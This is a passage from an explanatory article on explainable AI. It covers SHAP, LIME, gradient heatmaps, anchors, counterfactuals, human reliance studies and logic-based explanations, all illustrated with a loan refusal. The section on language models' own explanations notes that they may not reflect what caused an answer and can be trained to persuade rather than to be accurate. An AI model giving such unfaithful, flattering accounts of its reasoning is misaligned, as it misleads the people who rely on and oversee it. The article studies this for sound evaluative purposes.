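- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The theorem determines how to divide the total once every coalition has a value, but not what those values should be. Some logicians think the usual choice of values is a mistake, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives examples in which even exact scores are misleading.

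Exact scores also take a lot of computation, since 30 features have more than a billion coalitions. Kernel SHAP approximates the scores for any model. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but takes its weights from the theory. With M features, a coalition of size s gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly.

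Approximations like this often treat features as independent even when they are not. If income and credit history are correlated, the method will run the model on many unlikely combinations of the two. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the model's outputs for these combinations are unreliable because it saw few of them in training. They add that such combinations may still be useful to a user who wants to know how the model treats unusual inputs.

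### Heatmaps from gradients

For neural networks, a method can use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. For a photograph, the gradients of all the pixels form a heatmap.

The small network for the loan decision computes 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. For the refused applicant the sum is −2, so a slight change in any feature leaves the output at zero. All three gradients are zero, and her heatmap would be blank.

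Integrated gradients deals with such flat regions by starting from a baseline input b and adding up the gradients along the straight path from b to x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

If the baseline is an applicant with all three features, (1,1,1), the scores are −1 for income and −1/2 for each of the other two. They add up to −2, the change in the network's output from the baseline to the refused applicant. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, with every pixel at zero. The loan model's equivalent is (0,0,0), which is the refused applicant herself, so every score would be zero.

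Other methods change the gradient to get clearer maps. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

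Two other methods avoid scores. One uses anchors. An anchor is a rule about the input, such as "no stable income", under which the prediction almost always stays the same. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, defines a rule's precision as the expected share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision. It estimates precision by sampling, much as LIME does, so the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses anchors and LIME together.

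For the refused applicant, "no stable income" has 100% precision and covers half of all inputs. "No credit history and no collateral" is just as precise but covers only a quarter. "No credit history" covers half, with 75% precision. If the lender asks for 95% precision, the anchor is "no stable income". If it asks for only 70%, "no credit history" also qualifies and has the same coverage, so the method could return the reason given in the misleading letter. Because precision is estimated from a sample, a rule may also have exceptions that the sample missed but a solver could find.

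A counterfactual method searches for the nearest input with a different decision. For this applicant there are two, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), each requiring two changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactuals to help them understand decisions, contest them or change future ones. Counterfactuals are easy to check but harder to choose, because someone has to define the distance between inputs and decide, for example, whether a year of repaid debts is a smaller change than acquiring property.

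### When a second run gives a different answer

LIME usually works from a random sample, so two runs on the same prediction can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues had called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of how it weights the samples.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that LIME's weighting makes its explanations unstable. They ran LIME twice on the same photograph, using 16,384 copies each time and changing only the random seed. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. This index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of five patches with that score share at most two.

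Suppose LIME divides a photograph into 20 patches and makes copies in which each patch is greyed out with a probability of one half. A typical copy has ten grey patches and, with the default σ of 0.25 for images, a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with a single grey patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. The chance of drawing a copy with at most one grey patch is about 1 in 50,000, so most runs of 16,384 copies contain none. In those runs, the weights are so small that the complexity penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

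GLIME mainly improves on LIME by drawing the copies close to the original, instead of drawing them from everywhere and then discounting the distant ones. One version provably converges to the same explanation as LIME, and needs far fewer samples to do so. This makes the explanation repeatable, but someone still has to choose σ.

Exact SHAP scores for a given model don't vary from run to run, but retraining may change the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a lender that retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed. If income and the ratio of debt to income are closely related, one version may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on the ratio. A ranking of the two features must then either change between versions or be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to stop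 ranking them against each other.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. They suggest averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general. It suits the refused applicant less, because her refusal came from one particular model, which the average may not describe.

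### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights classifies images no better than chance, so a heatmap that explained the original network should change a great deal.

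Plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced different pictures when researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same pictures however much of the network was random. The results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the bird, were soon unrelated to the original ones. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values or by their distance from a baseline, so the shape of the input image can show through whatever the network computes.

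In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels had no relation to the images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any network, produced very similar pictures.

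So Lapuschkin and colleagues were right to edit the horse pictures as well, instead of relying on the heatmaps alone.

Critics have questioned how much the randomization test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can confound the comparison. It describes specially designed tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well in modified tests. The picture itself could be one such factor, since the maps of two very different networks may both highlight a bird if it is the only object in the photograph. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies heatmaps to measurements over time, takes the criticism to mean that nobody should compare methods by this test alone, but still uses a version of it.

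Other researchers have modified saliency methods to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a version of gradient-times-input whose maps no longer show the outline of a handwritten 3 when the network is trained on randomized data. But a method can pass without explaining anything. A program that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because the speckle would change with the weights.

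### Several methods, one prediction

Data scientists often run more than one method on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such tools, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since the methods use different scales.

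Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and used them to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One of the models was a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features. For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

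Agreement looked higher when the researchers counted only how many of the top five features two methods shared, but this score can't fall below 60%, because any two lists of five features out of seven have at least three in common. With news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position.

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both worked with large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

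Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

The methods also give different answers for the loan refusal, where every calculation is exact, so their disagreement doesn't mean that all but one of them must be wrong.

| Method | Explanation of the refusal (0,0,0) | What it describes |
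|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | Income 0.75, credit history 0.25, collateral 0.25 | The linear trend over all eight inputs |
| SHAP | Income −5/24, credit history −1/12, collateral −1/12 | The gap from the average applicant |
| Gradient | Zero for all three | The effect of a tiny change |
| Integrated gradients from (1,1,1) | Income −1, credit history −1/2, collateral −1/2 | The gap from an applicant who has everything |
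| Anchor, 95% precision | No stable income | A condition that keeps the refusal in place |
| Counterfactual | Get an income and either of the others | The smallest change that reverses it |

Molnar and colleagues make the main argument in defense of these methods, which is that a user should state the question before choosing a method, and that many apparent failures come from using a method built for something else. They trained a model on twenty features of pure noise, which it memorized. SHAP showed that the model relied on those features. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens a model's predictions, showed that none of them mattered on new data. Both results were correct, because the model used the features but they did not help it predict new data.

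The reply works well for the loan table, where anyone can see which question each method answers. It works less well for a large network, because a disagreement could come from different questions, sampling noise or an error, and the user has no table to check. A builder can also design a model to mislead these methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. But agreement is useful evidence only if the methods could have disagreed, so a lender that has trained its model for agreement can no longer treat that agreement as an independent check.

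### What complete and linear attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from such scores. The theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

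Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as an applicant's income increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Let the sensitivity of her method be the chance that it detects a rise, and its specificity the chance that it correctly rules one out, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who guesses "rise" at random 70% of the time detects 70% of rises and correctly rules out 30% of the other cases, so the two rates add up to 100%. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

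The proof changes the model in places that don't matter for the question. If a model scores people on income alone, an applicant's SHAP score is her output minus the average output. Suppose she earns €30,000 and two versions of the model both give her 0.4, but around €30,000 the output rises with income in one and falls in the other. If both versions average 0.6 over all applicants, her SHAP score is −0.2 in both. The averages can always be made to match by adjusting the outputs for people who earn far more or far less, which doesn't change what a small raise would do for her.

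The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough for that adjustment, such as ordinary neural networks. Linear models are not flexible enough, and attributions work for them. The theorem also does not apply directly to the loan table, because each feature there has only two values.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether this worst case also arises in models trained on real data, using eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took twenty test cases. They moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range to see how the output changed, then checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction would raise the output and whether the feature mattered locally. On simple tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method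 was about as good as chance, but the features tested were single pixels, and people usually read heatmaps by region.

The experiment answers the objection fairly well for tabular data. It still tests SHAP on a question about small changes, whereas SHAP measures the gap from an average. A lender could accept the theorem and keep using SHAP to describe that gap. But people read the scores as answers to the question about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements for patients had no effect on the overall result.

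Their remedy is to decide what one wants to know and then test it directly, by running the model many times with the relevant features changed. For the refused applicant, one run shows that an income alone isn't enough, and another shows that an income and a good credit history are. With 30 yes/no features, a computer can quickly try all 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, but trying every combination would take more than a billion runs.

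### A language model's own explanation

Most people now get explanations by asking a chatbot why it gave an answer. It replies in fluent sentences, with no scores or heatmaps to interpret.

When asked to explain its answer, a language model writes the explanation much as it writes anything else, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. The explanation may match what led to the answer, but nothing guarantees this. As with a text generator attached to a classifier, training that rewards replies people like can make the explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer can then depend on the written steps, but also on something in the question that the steps leave out.

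Anyone who can rerun the model can test such an account in the way Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applications, and it explains a refusal by pointing to a thin credit history. The lender can improve the credit history in the file, change nothing else and run the model again. If the model still refuses, the credit history wasn't enough to explain the decision. The lender can also change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the applicant's address. If that reverses the decision, the explanation left out something that mattered. The model may answer differently each time it reads the same application, so the lender has to run each version several times and compare how often the model refuses.

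A high score on one such test doesn't prove that a model's explanations are faithful. An explanation of the refusal might pass every test that changes the credit history or the address, yet omit a sentence in the application that influenced the decision but was never edited in testing.

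## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Few papers on explainable AI report a test with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. Suh and colleagues read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, described some kind of human study.

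The true share is probably higher. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract put a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It didn't look for "user study" or "participants", so it would miss *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), whose abstract describes an experiment with 274 participants. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had tested with users, nearly thirty times their own figure. Some of the 18,254 papers may not have needed a user test. For example, when a paper uses explanations to make a scientific discovery, experts can check the discovery itself.

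Some of the 128 human studies are weak evidence. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many asked only whether people thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously bad ones. The lender's misleading letter about credit history might well pass such a test.

### Separating the advice from the explanation

A loan officer who sees a recommendation and an explanation may make better decisions because of the recommendation alone. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment therefore has to include people who get only the recommendation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared decisions made with no AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

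Most recent studies also record what people decide before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 used this two-step design. Without the first step, an officer who agrees with the model may have relied on it or may simply have reached the same answer herself. With it, researchers can calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switches to the model's correct answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right.
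- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own correct answer, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong.

Suppose she judges 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| | Model right (80) | Model wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 50, keeps her answer in all | 10, keeps her answer in 4 |
| Officer wrong at first | 30, switches in 21 | 10, stays wrong in all |

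Her relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. The advice raised her accuracy from 60% to 75%. If an explanation leads her to accept every recommendation, her accuracy rises to 80% and her relative self-reliance falls to zero. This would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy, although the lender could have got the same result by following the AI's recommendations without her.

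Something similar may happen in practice. Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations that listed important features helped people accept good advice from the AI (relative AI reliance) but made no significant difference to how well they rejected bad advice (self-reliance).

### The same explanation, two kinds of task

Casolin and colleagues compared explanations that highlight features with explanations that show similar cases, and with a combination of the two. None of the three improved any form of reliance compared with AI advice alone. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

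Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation within a single decision. They gave 27 students up to 16 visual puzzles, each with a missing panel. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines written by a language model.

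Accuracy was 37.0% at the first stage, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence at the same stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. So the explanations made the students more confident without making them more accurate. But the design may have made the students reluctant to change their answers, because they had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation. And with only 27 people, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

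Cohen and colleagues then ran two experiments in which each student saw the advice and any explanation at once. In the first, 100 students solved ten hard visual puzzles, and the AI was right about six of them. Students working alone got 24.6% right, while those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference.

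The second experiment had 80 students and used ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI again got six right, but the students' results were very different from those in the first experiment.

| Support | Accuracy | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
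| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The students who read the language model's explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They followed good advice more often and caught more mistakes, though they still missed more than half. This is the most encouraging result of the three studies, but each group had only 20 students. The two experiments also used different AI models and different explanations, so the change from pictures to words may not explain the difference.

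The experts' explanations came from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues on whether people and AI perform better together. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that the recommendations in that experiment improved performance, but the explanations did not improve it further.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language-model explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result for an AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when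 it gave separate advice for each kind of data. People did not become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. A lender would have to decide whether gains of this size justify the time officers spend reading the explanations.

### What the pooled results measure

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled more than 100 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The gap was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g; 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, puts the gap at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

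The officer who improved from 60% to 75% would count as a loss in these figures, because the model alone scores 80%. The figures also cover AI assistance in general, so they don't show what explanations contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

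*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is a meta-analysis in which people with explained AI advice did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people with unexplained advice. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies.

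But an average can hide differences between tasks. Pooling the visual puzzles and the law-school questions would show a moderate benefit that neither experiment found. The participants also have little in common with loan officers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

Studies of professionals often measure trust instead of decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, includes three studies of explanations for tabular data. In all three, explanations were associated with greater trust among clinicians, but one study did not clearly report how many people answered or how it measured trust. Based on two of the studies, the review also warns that badly used explanations can lead to too much trust or too little.

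### When people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason for the mixed results, which Casolin and colleagues summarize. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of accepting a wrong answer, and they accept the advice unchecked if checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In a series of five studies, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when good performance paid better.

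A loan officer can check "no stable income" against the payslips in a minute. She is much less likely to check a chart of 30 feature scores, and it isn't clear what she would check it against. Ease of checking may also explain the difference between the puzzles and the law-school questions. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the question it refers to, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation into a spatial pattern takes extra effort.

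Motivation alone does not seem to be enough to stop people from accepting wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from 40 images of virtual creatures, with AI advice that was wrong for 12 of the images. One group could earn a bonus of £4.50 instead of £1.50, and read that the disease was life-threatening. This group took longer to decide and accepted more of the wrong advice. Johnson suggests that the images may have been too complex for people to verify their own judgments, so they deferred to the AI under pressure. The experiment did not include explanations, so it doesn't show what people would have done with an easy way to check the advice.

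Some changes to how people receive advice work better than the usual explanations. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance, and feature-based and example-based explanations among those that had no effect. But less overreliance doesn't guarantee better decisions. Kornowicz describes an experiment in which people received advice only on request or after a wait. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw explained advice immediately, but they performed no better overall.

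An explanation can also help before any particular recommendation appears. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand any case over to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and so delegated more often and more effectively. A lender could similarly teach loan officers the model's general rule and let them choose which applications to decide themselves.

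### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller, whose survey of how people explain things appeared in 2017, proposed a larger change in 2023. He argued that a recommendation gives people a conclusion to accept or reject, which isn't how they make good decisions. Experienced decision-makers narrow the options down to a few and then look for evidence for and against each. In his framework, Evaluative AI, a system shows the likely options and lets the person explore the evidence without recommending any of them. The loan officer could ask what suggests that the applicant will repay and what suggests otherwise, then make her own decision instead of being shown "refuse".

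Kornowicz tested one part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 facts about four individuals and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. The AI was a logistic regression, and the evidence for and against came from SHAP scores, shown as bars and as text. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

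| Support | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Miller's method came last in accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the method did harm. The model scored 0.178 on these cases, only a little better than people without help, so any support had little room to improve their estimates.

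More worryingly, only 63% of the Evaluative AI group opened both sides of the evidence for all four individuals. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, this group also mentioned fewer facts, an average of 1.6 compared with 3.1 among those without AI. The method was supposed to make people reason for themselves, but they seem to have left some of the reasoning to the system.

Another 2024 experiment, by Le and colleagues, found the opposite. Kornowicz reports that participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features, and made better decisions with Miller's approach without taking longer. That task had far fewer features, and some of the evidence was visible from the start. Kornowicz also cites a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. So withholding the recommendation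 may help in some settings, though it can't help people who don't look at the evidence.

These experiments are strongest as evidence against using feature scores to judge single recommendations. The scores describe which inputs influenced the model's recommendation, but the officer wants to know whether the recommendation is right. If the refused applicant's income is missing from her file by mistake, her SHAP scores will be the same as if she had no income. The officer can find the mistake only by comparing the entry with something outside the model, such as a payslip.

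The explanations that helped most in these studies were about text that people could read for themselves. The law-school questions were one case. In another, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that laypeople interpreting radiology reports made more accurate decisions when the AI's advice came with an explanation. This pattern fits the idea that an explanation works when it is easy to check, but that is still a conjecture because neither study varied only how hard the explanation was to check.

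### Do explanations help developers?

Developers have more training and more time, but they also misread explanations. Kornowicz cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists struggled with explanation tools that resemble bar charts. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 with LIME and 22 with SHAP. The model was a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers hid the names of its five features because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates.

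Each person studied three explained examples and then predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model got wrong. Of the 92 answers, 35 (38%) were correct, 43 were wrong and 14 were "I do not know". Picking one of the three classes at random would give 33% correct. SHAP users often failed to foresee the model's mistake, which is what a developer most needs to see, and named the home's true price class instead.

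The participants then studied explanations of homes that the model had misclassified, along with counterfactual examples, and answered again. They got 54 of the 92 answers right (59%). Some of this large improvement may have come from practice, because the questions and the test homes were the same as before.

The way the charts were drawn caused some of the errors. SHAP's charts changed scale from one home to the next, so a feature could have a long bar even when its contribution was tiny. Participants also misjudged their own understanding. In an earlier task, 15 of them found the second of two cases easier than the first, but none of them answered the questions about the second case correctly. A developer who feels that an explanation has made a model clear should therefore test that impression by predicting some of its outputs.

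Explanations have still exposed real faults in some cases, such as the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag. The researchers who found those faults could test their suspicions on the model, whereas Jalali's participants saw a few charts and could not run the model.

### The people whom models judge

Participants in nearly all of these experiments were in the loan officer's position, receiving advice they could accept or reject. The refused applicant has no such choice. She needs to find errors in her file, contest the decision or learn what to change, so overreliance is not her main problem.

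Studies of how people feel about automated decisions don't settle whether explanations help with any of that. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* describes a study of content moderation in which people were told why content had been taken down. They found removals by humans and AI together more trustworthy and acceptable than the same removals by humans alone. The study compared two kinds of moderator, so it doesn't show how much the explanations mattered.

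Greater acceptance could be a bad sign, since a convincing but false reason can stop an applicant from contesting a mistake. In a useful experiment, researchers would put errors into some applicants' files and count how many applicants found them with each kind of explanation. They could also ask applicants with correct files what they would change, then rerun the model with those changes.

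## What counts as an explanation in logic?

The reason given in the letter, the refused applicant's poor credit history, sounded reasonable, and the anchors method could have produced the same reason if the lender had set the precision low enough. Researchers in logic-based explanation rule out such reasons by defining an explanation as a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of her. A poor credit history doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model approves people with an income and collateral.

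### Guaranteeing a decision and changing it

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sets out the standard definitions. Let F be the set of all features, numbered from 1 to m. An input x = (x₁, …, xₘ) gives each feature a value, and the feature space is the set of all possible inputs. The classifier is a function κ (kappa) that assigns a class to every input. If the applicant's own values are v = (v₁, …, vₘ), then κ(v) is the decision she received. A set of features X is sufficient for that decision if

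for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

In other words, everyone who matches her on the features in X gets the same decision, however much they differ otherwise. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Without that condition, a lender could "explain" any decision by listing everything in the file.

The definition of a contrastive explanation has "some" in place of "every". A set of features Y can change the decision if

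for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation if changing their values can change the decision, but changing only some of them cannot. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) describe abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?"

For the refusal (0,0,0), there are only eight sets of features to try.

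| Fixed at her values | Free to vary | Inputs covered | Approvals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 8 | 3 |
| Income | Credit history, collateral | 4 | 0 |
| Credit history | Income, collateral | 4 | 1 |
| Collateral | Income, credit history | 4 | 1 |
| Income, credit history | Collateral | 2 | 0 |
| Income, collateral | Credit history | 2 | 0 |
| Credit history, collateral | Income | 2 | 0 |
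| All three | None | 1 | 0 |

A fixed set is sufficient if its row has no approvals. Five sets are sufficient, but three of them add unnecessary features to income, so the abductive explanations are {income} and {credit history, collateral}. A free set can change the decision if its row has at least one approval. Three free sets can, but the one with all three features contains more than she needs, so the contrastive explanations are {income, credit history} and {income, collateral}.

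An abductive explanation doesn't have to be the shortest one. {Credit history, collateral} qualifies even though {income} is shorter, because neither credit history nor collateral is enough alone.

A lender that gives the applicant only one abductive explanation could also mislead her about what to do next. "You have no stable income" is a complete and correct reason for this refusal because it guarantees the outcome, but finding a job would not be enough to get her the loan.

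### Contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

According to the contrastive explanations, she can get the loan by changing her income and credit history, or her income and collateral. Changing any one of these alone is not enough.

These explanations name the features to change but not the new values. This makes no difference with yes/no features, which have only one other value. If the model used a loan applicant's income in euros, the explanation {income} would mean that some other income would get her the loan, but it wouldn't specify the amount. A solver usually proves this by finding one such income, which the lender could pass on to her, but it might be far more than she needs. The definition also allows features she can't change, such as her age.

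If a model has more than two outcomes, the change may not lead to the one she wants. Suppose the lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to staff. A contrastive explanation only has to show how to avoid refusal, so following it might get her referred instead of approved. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that their definition is looser than Miller's, in which the listener has a particular alternative in mind, but they note that one can easily specify the desired outcome in advance.

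A nearest counterfactual is a complete input, the closest to the original by some measure of distance. Contrastive explanations don't need a measure of distance, so they may not correspond to nearest counterfactuals. For example, a model might approve a loan applicant who has an income, a good credit history and collateral, but reject her if she lost either her income or both of the other two. {Income} and {credit history, collateral} are then both contrastive explanations of the approval, but if distance is the number of changed features, only losing her income gives a nearest counterfactual.

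A nearest counterfactual can also change too many features to count as a contrastive explanation. Suppose someone could qualify by earning €20,000 more, or by earning €1,000 more and paying off a €500 debt. Measured in euros, the nearest counterfactual changes both income and debt. But {income, debt} is not a contrastive explanation, because earning €20,000 more is enough on its own. *From Explanations to Queries* (Arenas, 2025) therefore lists contrastive explanations and the "minimum change required" as separate questions to ask of a model.

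Contrastive explanations are also related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, to make a classifier change its answer. *Logic-Based Explainability* shows that the two definitions are equivalent, apart from a limit on the size of the alteration. The alteration may be useful advice or a way to fool the model, depending on what the features mean.

### Why each kind determines the other

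Each abductive explanation of the refusal shares a feature with each contrastive one. The abductive explanation {income} shares income with both contrastive explanations, {income, credit history} and {income, collateral}. The other abductive explanation, {credit history, collateral}, shares credit history with the first and collateral with the second.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set in the collection. It is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. For any decision, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

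The proof starts from the fact that every row of the table either guarantees the refusal or allows a change. If X is not sufficient, some input matches the applicant's on X but gets a different decision. The two inputs differ only in features outside X, so changing those features can change the decision. X is therefore sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it can't change the decision.

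The features outside X can change the decision exactly when they include all the features of some contrastive explanation. So X is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument works in the other direction, because Y can change the decision exactly when it contains at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

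Marques-Silva traces this result to Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis, published in 1987. Reiter wanted to find the broken parts of a device that malfunctions. If the device's design and an engineer's observations together imply that at least one of parts A and B is broken, then A and B form a conflict. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would account for everything observed, so it has to include at least one part from every conflict.

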